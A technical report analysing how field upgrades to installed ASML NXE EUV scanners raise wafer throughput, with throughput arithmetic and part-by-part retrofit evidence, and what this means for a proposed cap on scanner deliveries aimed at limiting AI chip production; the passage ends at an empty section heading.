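# ASML field upgrades for installed NXE EUV scanners: the capacity they add and what a cap on deliveries would have to cover

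## EUV scanners, their throughput, and what a field upgrade changes

An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner prints chip patterns on silicon wafers with light of 13.5 nm wavelength. Chipmakers use it for the finest layers of their most advanced chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only manufacturer of EUV scanners. It also works on scanners it has already delivered. Some of that work keeps them running at their original speed, and some makes them faster, which lets a factory print more wafers without buying another machine.

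A chip consists of many layers, which a factory (a "fab") builds one at a time. For each layer, the fab deposits a material on the wafer, coats it with a light-sensitive film called photoresist, prints a pattern into the film, develops it, and etches away the excess material. Making a chip takes up to six months, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025. Only some layers need EUV. Fabs print the others with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use longer wavelengths. The number of advanced wafers a fab can finish therefore depends partly on how many EUV layers each wafer needs and how many wafers its EUV scanners can expose in a day.

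### One wafer's path through the scanner

According to ASML, the process of making EUV light starts with a generator that shoots molten tin droplets through a chamber at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake shape, and a much stronger pulse turns it into a plasma that emits EUV light. This happens 50,000 times a second. The collector, a mirror shaped like the inside of a headlight, gathers the light and directs it into the scanner through a point called the intermediate focus. Source power is the EUV power, in watts, that reaches this point.

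The plasma also throws off tin debris, which would ruin the collector if a stream of gas did not carry most of it away. The collector still has to be replaced, typically after well over a year, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*.

Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the light travels through a near-vacuum and mirrors replace the lenses used in older machines, as IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* explains. A first group of mirrors shapes the beam and sends it to the reticle, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer. A second group, the projection optics, shrinks the pattern to a quarter of its size and focuses it on the wafer. Each reflection loses some light, and much less power reaches the wafer than passes the intermediate focus.

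A robot called the wafer handler places each wafer on one of two moving tables, the wafer stages. At the measuring position, sensors map the height of the wafer's surface and find its alignment marks. Meanwhile, the other stage moves a wafer that the sensors have just measured under the light to expose it. The stages then swap places. ASML calls this two-stage design TWINSCAN. It lets the scanner measure wafers with little or no added time, as long as measuring takes no longer than exposing.

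The scanner prints the wafer one rectangle, or field, at a time. Each field is at most 26 by 33 mm. To print one, the scanner moves the reticle and the wafer in step so that a band of light sweeps across both, then moves the wafer into position for the next field. After the last field, the handler takes the wafer out, and the fab develops the resist.

### Wafers per hour, and at what dose

ASML (2025, glossary) defines throughput as the number of wafers a system can process per hour (wph). The throughput in a specification is the rate under acceptance-test conditions. For one early model, ASML gives those conditions as 96 full-size fields per wafer and a dose of 20 mJ/cm².

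Dose is the light energy that reaches each square centimetre of the wafer. A given resist and pattern need a given dose to print properly. If source power stays the same, a higher dose takes longer because the stage must move the wafer more slowly through the light. The cycle also includes overhead time, when no light is exposing the wafer, such as the moves from one field to the next and the exchange of the two stages. A better source does not shorten this overhead.

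An EUV scanner's throughput depends on the dose. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400C*, the product page for a 2019 model, gives a throughput of at least 170 wph at 20 mJ/cm² and at least 135 wph at 30 mJ/cm². Without the doses, these figures could be mistaken for those of two different models. The second dose is 50% higher, but throughput is only about a fifth lower because overhead time does not grow with dose. Chen, a moderator on the semiconductor forum SemiWiki, explained a 2020 ASML chart by saying that stage speed limits throughput at low doses and source power limits it at high doses.

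ASML's own engineers often avoid quoting either quantity alone. In slides that EUV Litho (2017) published, they plotted throughput against source power divided by dose. On such a chart, 250 W at 20 mJ/cm² and 500 W at 40 mJ/cm² are the same point. (The formula behind the curve comes in the next section.)

ASML gave the headline throughput ratings of its 3400 models at a dose of 20 mJ/cm², but it rates the later models at 30 mJ/cm². Comparing the headline numbers directly therefore understates the improvement.

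Production wafers can also need much more light than the 30 mJ/cm² used in the test. A SemiWiki forum post based on ASML's 2021 conference papers gave a dose of 80 mJ/cm² for one dense pattern of contact holes, the small openings that connect one layer to another. The high dose was meant to suppress random printing defects. The post is weak evidence of what any particular fab does, but it shows why a scanner may run well below its rated speed on a difficult layer.

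Downtime reduces output further, so the same contributor estimated wafers per day (wpd) by multiplying the hourly figure by 24 and then by 0.85, the average availability in one of the ASML papers. By that method, a scanner running at 135 wph would expose about 2,750 wafers in a day. The scanner would presumably also sit idle at times waiting for wafers, which would lower the real count.

Scanners differ in overlay as well as speed. Overlay is the accuracy with which one layer lines up with another, and chipmakers need it to improve as features shrink, because a misplaced edge can ruin the chip. The journalist Paul van Gerven reported in *ASML's high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools* that the overlay between machines is 0.9 nm for ASML's NXE:3800E, against 1.1 nm for the model before it. If an upgrade made an older scanner as fast as a newer one but left its overlay unchanged,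 the two would still not be interchangeable on the most demanding layers.

### The NXE models

NXE is ASML's family of EUV scanners with a numerical aperture (NA) of 0.33. NA describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and it helps determine the smallest feature a scanner can print. All NXE models have the same NA, so they differ mainly in throughput, overlay and reliability. ASML's newer EXE family has an NA of 0.55 and prints finer features. The industry calls the two families low-NA and high-NA.

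The NXE:3400B brought EUV into volume production of chips at the 7 and 5 nm nodes (a node is a generation of chipmaking technology, and its name is no longer a literal size). The NXE:3400C followed in the second half of 2019 with higher productivity and a more modular design, according to AnandTech's *EUV wafers processed and TWINSCAN machine uptime*. The NXE:3600D, for the 5 and 3 nm nodes and advanced memory, improved overlay and is 15% to 20% more productive than the 3400C at the same dose, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*. The current model, the NXE:3800E, has a stronger source and a new lower section with faster wafer stages and a new wafer handler. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* describes this lower section as common to the EXE machines. ASML plans to begin shipping the next, faster model, the NXE:3800F, in 2027 and to reach full volume in 2028, according to MarketBeat's *ASML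 Q1 earnings call highlights* (2026).

### New machines, upgrades, maintenance and process changes

A fab may start to produce more EUV wafers because of a new scanner, a field upgrade, maintenance, or a change in the chipmaker's own process. These causes can be hard to tell apart from outside the fab.

A new model is a complete machine with a new design. ASML normally tests it in its own factory, ships it, and tests it again at the customer's site. Each machine is one delivery, so these deliveries are easy to count.

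A field upgrade is hardware or software that ASML installs on a scanner at the customer's site to raise its performance above the specification at delivery. ASML calls an upgrade that raises throughput a productivity enhancement package, or PEP. The amount of work varies widely. In its accounting notes, ASML treats some upgrades as complete on delivery, while others need so much installation that it books the revenue gradually, measuring progress by labour hours or the machine's performance. In April 2026, ASML (2026) announced that it had raised the throughput of the NXE:3800E from 220 to 230 wafers per hour, a small increase that existing owners can get as an upgrade. Other upgrades may go much further, since ASML's *Strategic report* also refers to "upgrading older systems to improved models".

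The distinction between a new model and an upgrade is not always clear, because part of a new model's speed can arrive after the machine does. ASML had delivered a number of 3800Es before the model reached its full specification, and in 2025 it brought many of them up to that specification inside customers' fabs. Roger Dassen wrote in *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* that these upgrades moved a substantial portion of EUV system revenue into installed base revenue, which is what ASML earns from machines already in the field.

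Maintenance restores a scanner to its specified performance, while an upgrade improves on it. For example, as the collector mirror degrades, less light gets through and exposures take longer, and a clean mirror returns the scanner to its specified speed. ASML provides maintenance under warranty for the first 12 months and afterwards through service contracts or separate sales of parts and labour. In practice, maintenance and upgrades can be hard to tell apart, because the same engineers may do both and a replacement part could be a better version of the old one. ASML's headline accounts also combine service and upgrade sales in a single figure, Installed Base Management.

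A chipmaker can get more from its scanners by changing its own process, without any delivery from ASML. It might adopt a resist that needs less light, redesign a chip so that fewer layers need EUV, or schedule its wafers so that the scanner waits less. The effect can be as large as that of an upgrade. On the ratings above, a fab that printed a layer at 20 instead of 30 mJ/cm² on an NXE:3400C would go from 135 to 170 wph on that layer. A fab cannot count on a gain like this, because concern about random defects pushes it toward higher doses.

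### Why a cap on deliveries raises the question of upgrades

A delivery cap is a limit, set by an agreement or a law, on how many new EUV scanners ASML may ship. The case for one starts from the concentration of the supply chain, because advanced AI chips depend on EUV, one company makes the scanners, and, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out, one chipmaker, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls control over chipmaking equipment and fabs "the most upstream enforcement point", and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restrictions on EUV machines among the ways to halt dangerous AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) includes export controls on chipmaking inputs in a draft agreement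 led by the United States and China. These proposals mostly concern who may have the equipment. A cap would instead limit how much of it anyone could add, in the hope of limiting how many AI chips the world can make. But chip output depends on how many wafers the scanners can process, and field upgrades can raise that number without any new scanners being delivered. In April 2026, ASML described its installed-base business as "a very fast way for our customers to increase their capacity". Even the modest upgrade from 220 to 230 wafers per hour, on 23 scanners, adds as much rated throughput as one more NXE:3800E.

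## Calculating the gain from a faster source or faster stages

An upgrade can shorten a wafer's cycle by bringing more light to the wafer, which shortens the exposure of each field, or by cutting overhead time. A simple formula separates the two effects, and ASML's two published ratings for the NXE:3400C are enough to calculate its values.

### The formula

The time a scanner spends on one wafer is its overhead time plus its exposure time. Exposure time rises in proportion to dose and falls in proportion to source power:

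time per wafer = overhead + k × dose ÷ source power

wafers per hour = 3,600 ÷ time per wafer in seconds

The constant k depends on the area the scanner exposes and on how much of the source's light is left after the mirrors. Kazuya Ota and colleagues worked through an example in a chapter published alongside Bakshi's *EUV Source Technology* in the mid-2000s, when EUV scanners were still experimental. Their 115 W source put 0.32 W on the wafer. The wafer needed 2.9 joules, so exposing it took 9 seconds. Overhead added 27 seconds, for a total of 36 seconds per wafer, or 100 wph. The numbers are out of date (the example assumed a resist that needed only 5 mJ/cm²), but the calculation still works the same way.

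In the formula, anything that brings more light to the wafer has the same effect as a stronger source, so "20% more source power" below could also mean mirrors that pass 20% more light.

ASML's engineers use the term "dose overhead" to mean the share of the source's power that they hold in reserve to correct for uneven pulses. The term is unrelated to overhead time. *EUV Source for High Volume Manufacturing* (Fomenkov, 2017) reports a reduction in this reserve from 50% to 10%. A smaller reserve leaves more usable power, which shortens exposure time.

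### Fitting the NXE:3400C

ASML rates the NXE:3400C at 170 wph at 20 mJ/cm² and 135 wph at 30 mJ/cm², or 21.2 and 26.7 seconds per wafer. The extra 10 mJ/cm² therefore adds about 5.5 seconds, so the full 30 mJ/cm² takes about 16.5 seconds, and the remaining 10.2 seconds are overhead.

The fit also gives a rough estimate of the fraction of the source's light that reaches the wafer. The 96 test fields cover 824 cm², more than the wafer's area, because the fields at the edge extend past the rim. Exposing them at 30 mJ/cm² takes about 25 joules in 16.5 seconds, or 1.5 W. ASML does not disclose what fraction of the light gets through, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*. Chen's *NXE:3400C (EUV) throughput vs. dose* gives a source power of 250 W for machines of that period. If the source ran at that power, the fraction would be about 0.6%.

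The split between exposure and overhead is approximate because both ratings are minimums. The same arithmetic would give 8.4 seconds of overhead if the scanner ran at 175 wph at the lower dose, or 12.1 seconds if it ran at 140 wph at the higher dose. The estimated gain from an upgrade varies less, with 20% more power raising throughput by between 10% and 13%.

The fit also assumes that stage speed does not limit the scan at 20 mJ/cm². This might be wrong, given Chen's explanation that the stage limits this model at low doses. If the stage does limit the scan at 20 mJ/cm², the light alone would have allowed more than 170 wph, and the fit understates the exposure time per mJ/cm². Exposure at 30 mJ/cm² would then take more than 16.5 seconds and overhead less than 10.2 seconds, so a stronger source would help more at that dose than the calculations below suggest.

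### Checks against other ASML figures

ASML's own throughput model gives nearly the same overhead. *High-NA EUV Progress and Outlook* (van Schoot, 2021) compares low-NA and high-NA scanners, assuming a 500 W source. The modeled low-NA scanner exposes 145 wph at 44 mJ/cm² and 100 wph at 79 mJ/cm². Solving for the two unknowns gives 10.8 seconds of overhead.

Two demonstrations on the older NXE:3400B, both at 20 mJ/cm², allow a check in which power varies instead of dose. Fomenkov reported 126 wph at 207 W, and SemiWiki reported 140 wph at 246 W from an ASML conference talk a few months later. Together they give 10.6 seconds per wafer that does not depend on source power. ASML may have changed other things on the machine between the two runs, so the close match could be partly luck. However, the formula also comes close to a third figure. When the first 3400B shipped, the news site CDRinfo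 reported that ASML expected it to run at 104 wph with 148 W, and the formula gives 101 wph at the same dose.

The formula is less accurate with a pellicle, a thin film that keeps particles off the reticle. The 140 wph demonstration did not use one. With a pellicle that transmitted 83% of the light, the scanner reached 100 wph, according to CDRinfo (2018). Light crosses the film twice, on its way to the reticle and back, so about 69% of it should remain, and the formula gives 111 wph. Perhaps the source ran at lower power in that test, or the light passed through another membrane.

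These checks suggest that about 10 or 11 seconds of overhead is a reasonable estimate for scanners of the 3400 generation. They are weaker evidence for later models, which have faster stages.

### Three upgrades to an NXE:3400C

Suppose ASML raises the source power of an NXE:3400C by 20% and changes nothing else. At 30 mJ/cm², exposure time falls from 16.5 to 13.7 seconds, the whole cycle falls to 23.9 seconds, and throughput rises from 135 to about 150 wph. The gain is only 11% because the overhead has not changed. Nine upgraded scanners would have about the same rated throughput as ten without the upgrade.

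If ASML instead leaves the source unchanged and cuts the overhead by 2 seconds, the cycle falls to 24.7 seconds and throughput rises to about 146 wph.

With both changes, the cycle takes 21.9 seconds and throughput rises by 29 wph to about 164 wph. This is slightly more than the sum of the separate gains, because saving a second raises throughput more when the cycle is already shorter. Five scanners with both upgrades could match the rated output of six without them.

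The value of each upgrade depends on the dose. The following figures use the same fit, with throughput in wph:

| Dose (mJ/cm²) | Before upgrade | 20% more power | 2 s less overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 170 | 186 (+9%) | 188 (+10%) |
| 30 | 135 | 150 (+11%) | 146 (+8%) |
| 50 | 96 | 109 (+14%) | 101 (+6%) |
| 80 | 67 | 77 (+16%) | 69 (+4%) |

Exposure takes up about four fifths of the cycle at 80 mJ/cm² but only about half at 20 mJ/cm², so extra power shortens the cycle more at the higher dose. The two upgrades give equal gains at about 22 mJ/cm², and the stronger source gives the larger gain at any higher dose. Results at ASML's test dose of 30 mJ/cm² may therefore understate the gain from a source upgrade for a fab whose difficult layers need much higher doses. Chen estimated, in an article on rising EUV doses, that even a scanner with a 500 W source would expose fewer than 100 wafers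 per hour at doses above 100 mJ/cm².

### Why extra power helps less and less

Each equal increase in source power adds less throughput than the one before, because it shortens the exposure time but not the 10.2 seconds of overhead per wafer. If the NXE:3400C starts at 250 W and gains 50 W at a time, throughput at 30 mJ/cm² rises from 135 wph to 150, 164, 176, 186 and 195 wph. The first 50 W adds about 15 wph and the fifth adds 9. Even with unlimited power and stages that could keep up, the overhead would limit the scanner to 353 wph.

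In practice the stages would limit the gain sooner, because a brighter band of light saves time only if the wafer moves through it faster. The fit gives a wafer speed of roughly 0.2 metres per second during a scan at 30 mJ/cm² and 0.3 metres per second at 20 mJ/cm². The reticle, whose pattern is four times as large, has to move four times as fast.

ASML's ratings show that the NXE:3400C can scan at the speed needed for 20 mJ/cm². At 30 mJ/cm², it would need 50% more power to reach that speed, and its throughput would then be 170 wph. The 20% upgrade is well below that limit. The ratings give no evidence that the stages can scan any faster, so the last three figures in the 50 W series (176, 186 and 195) may require faster stages. The 186 wph in the table for 20 mJ/cm² may require them too, because extra power adds nothing at that dose if the stages are already at their limit.

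Van Schoot's comparison shows this kind of plateau. The high-NA scanner exposes 185 wph at both 37 and 33 mJ/cm². If light were still the constraint, the scanner should be faster at the lower dose.

Scan speed also affects the overhead. The stage has to accelerate to scanning speed before each field, then brake and turn afterwards. At a given acceleration, a higher speed takes longer to reach, so a power upgrade could lengthen the overhead slightly. The formula ignores this effect. Van de Kerkhof, Jasper and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Enabling sub-10nm node lithography* that the extra power of the NXE:3400B, one of the older machines, required higher scan speeds.

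Higher acceleration is hard to achieve because the power a stage motor draws rises with the square of the acceleration. Van Schoot, Troost and colleagues (2017), in *High-NA EUV lithography enabling Moore's law in the next decade*, studied how to accelerate the reticle stage four times as hard for the high-NA machines. They found no workable solution with the existing stage, and even a better motor would have drawn nine times the power. Reducing that power meant making the stage lighter.

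### The 1,000 W demonstration

ASML demonstrated a 1,000 W source in April 2025, but a commercial version will take some time, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output by 50%* (2026), summarising a Reuters interview, reports that going from 600 W to 1,000 W would let a scanner process about 330 wafers per hour by 2030, up from 220 now. In April 2026, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, gave the date as 2031 in an interview that ASML published.

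This tests whether a stronger source alone could raise throughput from 220 to 330 wph. A wafer takes 16.4 seconds at 220 wph and 10.9 at 330 wph. Raising source power from 600 to 1,000 W cuts exposure time by 40%. For that cut alone to save 5.5 seconds, exposure must take 13.6 seconds of the present cycle, which leaves only 2.7 seconds for overhead. In that time the scanner would have to make all the moves between 96 fields and exchange the wafer stages.

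The starting power might be lower than 600 W. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (Van Gerven, 2026) says the 600 W source is the one on high-NA scanners. *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput in next-generation EUV lithography* (Hummler, 2024) gives more than 500 W for the 220 wph NXE:3800E. With a starting power of 500 W, the same calculation leaves 5.5 seconds of overhead, which is less extreme but still only about half the NXE:3400C's.

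The NXE:3800E has less overhead than the 3400C. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) lists faster wafer stages, a faster reticle stage and a faster wafer handler among the changes that raised the specification from 160 wph on the previous model to 220. The slides also give rough source powers, about 350 W for the previous model. If that model had 10 seconds of overhead, the 3800E would have about 7.6 seconds with a 500 W source, or 9.1 with a 600 W source. These are loose estimates, since the 350 W is only an order of magnitude and the previous model's overhead may have been less than 10 seconds.

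On those estimates, a 1,000 W source alone would raise the 3800E's throughput to between 270 and 300 wph. To reach 330, ASML would have to cut another 1 to 2.5 seconds from the overhead. The stages would also have to scan faster to use the extra light.

ASML's statements to journalists fit this. A spokesperson told heise online that the scanner also needs changes, because it must withstand the higher power permanently and move the masks faster. Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech, plans to increase speed* lists new wafer and reticle stages and projection optics that pass more light. With better optics, the mechanics would have to contribute less. If the optics passed a fifth more light, going from 600 W to 1,000 W would double the light at the wafer, as going from 500 W to 1,000 W does with the present optics. The 330 wph figure is therefore best read as a target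 for a whole redesigned machine, including the source.

With its present overhead, an older scanner such as the NXE:3400C would need about 23 times its present source power to reach 330 wph at 30 mJ/cm², and no source could take it to the 400 to 500 wph that van Gerven gives as the eventual projection. If ASML could fit a 1,000 W source to a 3400C that now runs at 250 W, and the stages could go no faster than they do in the 20 mJ/cm² test, throughput at 30 mJ/cm² would stop at 170 wph. But a layer that needs 80 mJ/cm² would also reach 170 wph, up from 67, because the new source would deliver that dose as fast as the present one delivers 20 mJ/cm². The example is only arithmetic, and the mirrors might not tolerate such power, but it shows that an upgrade with a modest effect on the rated throughput could still have a large effect on the slowest layers.

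### From rated throughput to a fab's output

Real product wafers differ from the test wafer in dose and number of exposures. In *Laser-produced plasma source productivity*, Hosler built a more detailed model for the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, with separate overheads per field, per wafer and per batch. His typical product needed 40 mJ/cm² and 127 exposures per wafer, against 20 mJ/cm² and 96 exposures in ASML's standard test at the time. The extra exposures require more moves between fields. If such moves make up nearly all of the 3400C's overhead, the extra ones would add about 3 seconds per wafer, and faster stages would be worth more than the table above suggests.

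Hosler also allowed for downtime and for the gradual loss of light as the collector gets dirty. He assumed that the scanner and the equipment around it would be available 73% of the time and in use for 90% of that, so the scanner would be processing wafers for about 66% of the day. An upgrade that raises wafers per hour could worsen these figures, for instance if a source running at higher power needed more maintenance. The 11% gain from a 20% stronger source would disappear if availability fell from 85% to 76%.

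The formula also applies only if ASML can install the stronger source or faster stages on a scanner already in a fab, and if the scanner can still place its patterns accurately at the higher speed. Both conditions depend on how the scanner is built.

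## Engineering evidence on which parts can be replaced in the field

Each newer NXE model is faster because ASML changed several parts at once. The owner of an older scanner can get only the changes that ASML can install in a working fab. ASML has publicly described some of these retrofits. Others are inferred, usually because ASML already replaces the part during routine maintenance or has shown a new version working on an older model.

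| Part | What changed | Main effect | Retrofit to an older scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive laser | More power (3600D, 3800E) | Shorter exposure | Higher source power documented on early models and the 3400B; inferred for the 3600D |
| Droplet generator | More and faster droplets (3800E) | Shorter exposure | Routine replacement documented; faster version inferred |
| Collector | Higher reflectivity | Shorter exposure | Shown on a 3600D at ASML; field installation inferred |
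| Source vessel | Modular design (3400C) | Less downtime | None documented |
| Stages and wafer handler | Faster (3400C, 3600D, 3800E) | Less overhead, faster scans | None documented; unlikely for the 3800E's lower section |
| Projection optics | Lower aberrations, better heat correction | Better overlay and imaging | None documented; unlikely |
| Control software | Varies | Either | Documented on the 3800E |

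### The laser and the tin droplets

Source power depends on the laser power that reaches the tin, the share of it converted to EUV light, the share of that light the collector reflects, and the reserve held back for dose control. *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (Fomenkov, 2019) gives these figures for ASML's 250 W source: 21.5 kW of laser power, 6% conversion, 41% reflectivity and a 10% reserve. Together they imply about 480 W, so other losses, perhaps in the gas, must remove nearly half. Raising laser power, conversion or reflectivity by a tenth should still raise source power by about a tenth.

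Maas and colleagues report that the NXE:3600D and NXE:3800E each have a more powerful drive laser than the model before them. The laser stands on the floor below the scanner and sends its beam up through a transport system, so engineers can probably work on much of the laser without opening the scanner's vacuum.

ASML has been raising source power in the field for a decade. ASML (2016) reported that by April 2016 it had rolled out an 80 W configuration to customers' sites and qualified a 125 W one. Fomenkov's roadmap shows the NXE:3400B's source starting at 200 W and later reaching 250 W, with a throughput upgrade for the scanner. The 3800E probably followed the same pattern, since ASML planned to introduce it at 400 W although its source had already exceeded 500 W in tests. Higher source power is therefore the most likely change in the 2025 field upgrades, although ASML's *Earnings Call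 Transcript* (2025) does not name the parts.

A source can also produce more light by hitting more droplets per second. At 250 W and 50,000 droplets per second, each droplet contributes 5 millijoules. To raise the rate, the droplets have to travel faster, because the plasma from one would deform the next if they were closer together. Fomenkov reports a spacing of 1.5 mm at 80,000 droplets per second, which works out at 120 metres per second. For the 3800E, Maas and colleagues report that faster, more frequent droplets also raised conversion efficiency by 10%.

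The droplet generator wears out. In 2019 it lasted a little over 700 hours on average in the field, so ASML had to replace it about once a month. ASML could presumably install a faster version in an older source during one of these replacements, but the laser would have to fire more often and the vessel would have to handle more tin.

Hydrogen gas does much of that cleaning. It slows the tin ions before they reach the collector, and hydrogen radicals turn deposited tin into a gas that the pumps can remove. The 3800E has a new tin management system, the Cold Flow Module, but it is unclear whether this fits an older vessel. Without it, a faster droplet generator might dirty the collector sooner. The 3600D's improved plasma control looks easier to retrofit, since it may consist largely of better timing and aim.

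### The collector

The collector is a mirror 650 mm across with about 50 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers, each pair roughly 7 nm thick. *In situ transformation and cleaning of tin-drop contamination on mirrors* (2018) describes it as an expensive consumable.

Chen reports in *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE* that, in 2021, a collector lost about 10% of its reflectivity after 200 billion pulses, or 46 days of continuous operation. Based on the fit for the NXE:3400C, a 10% loss of light lowers throughput at 30 mJ/cm² from 135 to about 126 wafers per hour. A replacement collector that reflects more light than the original did when new would recover that loss and make the scanner faster than its specification.

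ASML has built such a collector. Maas and colleagues call it the Next Generation Collector Module and present it with a demonstration of 185 wph on an NXE:3600D, which is specified at 160 wph. The collector may not account for the whole gain. If the 3600D has 8 to 10 seconds of overhead per wafer, going from 160 to 185 wph takes 27% to 32% more light. The collector in the 250 W source reflects 41% of the light, so the new one would have to reflect more than half to supply that increase alone. The specification is also a minimum, so the test machine may already have been faster than 160 wph.

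The demonstration showed that the collector works in a 3600D, and field engineers already replace collectors. It took place at ASML, so it does not document a field upgrade, but the evidence for this retrofit is stronger than for any other undocumented hardware retrofit.

### The modular vessel

The vessel encloses the plasma, the collector and the droplet equipment. For the NXE:3400C, ASML redesigned it with separate doors for the collector and servicing, and a droplet generator that engineers can refill without stopping the source. On earlier machines, they had to power the system down to refill it, according to WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* (2019). Fomenkov gives 28 hours for a collector swap on the 3400B and less than 8 on the 3400C.

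The new vessel gives the scanner more working hours but does not shorten a wafer's cycle. The number of hours gained depends on how long collectors last. In 2019, Fomenkov put collector lifetime at more than 100 billion pulses, or 23 days of continuous operation. With that lifetime, a scanner would need up to 16 swaps a year, and saving 20 hours on each would recover 3.6% of the year. This is close to the "up to 4%" availability advantage that ASML reported in slides published by EUV Litho in 2021, although faster tin refills must also have contributed. If a collector lasts a year, the faster swap recovers only 0.2% of the year.

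The same slides suggest that ASML had not converted all its older sources. They compare modular-vessel systems with "GWE" systems, apparently the earlier sources with simplified gas, water and electrical connections, so both types were still running in fabs. A conversion may be possible, since Fomenkov's roadmap shows the two as versions of one source generation, but there is no documented case.

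### Stages and wafer handling

Each NXE model since the 3400B has reduced mechanical delays. The 3400C has a faster wafer handler and faster reticle alignment. The 3600D has a faster chuck exchange (the swap of the two wafer stages). The 3800E has higher acceleration for both the wafer and reticle stages, and another new wafer handler.

The chuck exchange happens once per wafer, so making it half a second faster saves half a second per wafer. Faster acceleration shortens every move between fields. A wafer with 96 fields needs 95 of these moves, so saving 10 milliseconds on each saves almost a second. The wafer handler works in parallel with exposure and adds no time as long as it keeps up. At 160 wph it has 22.5 seconds to remove one wafer and deliver the next, but at 220 wph it has only 16.4. If an older handler needs 18 seconds, the scanner cannot exceed 200 wph, regardless of source power.

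The 3800E's stages and handler belong to its new lower section, which ASML calls the bottom module. Maas and colleagues describe the first 3800E as a bottom module, a middle module with the projection optics, a top module and a source. These modules make the machine easier to build and test in parts, but that does not mean ASML could take an installed 3600D apart and replace its lower section. The new stages would also need suitable motors, power, cooling and control electronics.

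ASML's published account of its upgrades does not include such a conversion. Its general phrase about upgrading older systems also covers DUV machines, where it may mean something different. In any case, a 3600D fitted with the lower section, source and optics of a 3800E would use most of the parts of a new 3800E, so the saving over a new machine would be small.

### Projection optics and mirror heating

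The projection optics limit an upgrade in two ways. Small errors in how the mirrors form the image, called aberrations, affect how accurately a pattern lands on the wafer. The mirrors also absorb light and warm up, which slightly changes their shape and adds to these errors.

*EUV-induced Hydrogen Plasma* (2021) gives a power of 50 W at the reticle for a 250 W source, and by the earlier estimate only about 1.5 W reaches the wafer. The reticle and the projection mirrors must absorb most of the difference, and doubling the source power would roughly double the heat. The 3800E's optics have lower aberrations, are more stable at high power, and include manipulators that adjust the mirrors to counter the heating. A 3600D with a 3800E's source might therefore print fast enough but not accurately enough.

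In July 2026, ASML's CFO, Roger Dassen, said that the 3600D uses its own projection optics from Zeiss and that ASML expected to use up the last of them that year, though one or two machines might slip into 2027 (ASML, *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). After that, ASML would build only 3800Es and 3800Fs.

Dassen was talking about new machines, so his answer shows that the two models use different optics, but not whether ASML could exchange them in a fab. ASML's presentations and investor calls describe no exchange of projection optics on an installed NXE scanner, even as a repair, though ASML may have done one without publicizing it. An exchange would probably be a major job, because engineers would have to open the middle of the machine and then realign the optics with both stages.

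The supply of optics is another obstacle to replacing them in the field. Zeiss optics were a major difficulty when ASML increased production in the past, according to AlphaSense's *ASML Holding NV Earnings* (2026), a summary of the April investor call. While demand for new scanners exceeds supply, a set of 3800E optics is worth more in a new machine than in an old one. A cap on new machines would weaken this reason to reserve optics for them, because Zeiss could still make more optics than ASML could use in new scanners.

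### How close a 3600D can come to a 3800E

The best evidence on speed is the demonstration at 185 wph, which is a little over 40% of the way from 160 to 220 wph. It shows that the 3600D's stages and wafer handler can run at that rate, at least in ASML's factory.

A stronger source might raise the 3600D's throughput slightly further. If the source now runs at 350 W and overhead is 10 seconds, exposure takes 12.5 seconds of the scanner's cycle. At 500 W, exposure would take 8.75 seconds and throughput would rise to about 192 wph. The starting power is uncertain, however, because customers were running at 250 W according to Chen's summary of the 2021 talk. If that included the 3600D, doubling the power would in theory give about 220 wph, but the stages would have to scan twice as fast as they do now, which nobody has publicly shown a 3600D doing.

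The speed gap is smaller on layers that need a high dose. Under the same assumptions, at 80 mJ/cm², a 3600D with a 500 W source would process 108 wafers per hour and a 3800E would process 116. The upgraded machine would therefore run at 93% of the newer one's speed, compared with 87% at 30 mJ/cm². A fab could send its high-dose layers to the upgraded 3600Ds if those machines' overlay was good enough.

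Overlay is harder to judge. Every 3600D must achieve 1.1 nm and every 3800E 0.9 nm, but in the acceptance tests that Maas and colleagues show, the best 3600Ds achieved 0.8 nm or better. Some 3600Ds therefore already meet the 3800E's specification at their original speed, though they might not with a much stronger source heating the mirrors.

Some of the difference also comes from the 3800E's more thermally stable reticle clamp and better stage dynamics, rather than its optics. ASML's 2023 roadmap included a package for the high-NA EXE:5000 that would raise throughput and improve overlay from 1.1 nm to below 0.8 nm. It seems likely that ASML planned to do this without new optics. If so, a 3600D's overlay might also have room to improve.

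Based on the public evidence, upgrades can close part of the speed gap between a 3600D and a 3800E, but probably not all of it. No documented upgrade brings the 3600D model as a whole to the 3800E's overlay.

### From a 3400B to a 3400C

The gap between the NXE:3400B and the NXE:3400C is much narrower. Fomenkov's 2019 roadmap lists an upgrade that takes the 3400B from 125 to 155 wph at 20 mJ/cm², compared with 170 for the 3400C. It also lists an upgrade that makes the 3400B's overlay equal to the 3400C's. The later roadmap from Maas and colleagues gives both models an overlay of 1.5 nm.

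The remaining 15 wph amounts to about 2 seconds per wafer. The 3400C's faster handling and the improved transmission of its optics each account for some of this. ASML's pages for the 3400B and the 3400C describe the Zeiss projection optics in nearly identical terms, with the same magnification and numerical aperture. It is unclear which mirrors ASML improved, or whether it could replace them in a 3400B.

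Many owners had reason to buy the available upgrades. WikiChip counts 45 deliveries of the 3400B from 2017 to 2019, and 9 of the 3400C by the end of 2019. In January 2020, ASML (2020) reported strong demand for field upgrades, "especially EUV", which it said customers used to add capacity quickly. Most of those upgrades must have gone to 3400Bs or older machines. A fully upgraded 3400B would be close to a 3400C in speed and overlay, but it would still take longer to service because it lacks the modular vessel.

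### What software can unlock

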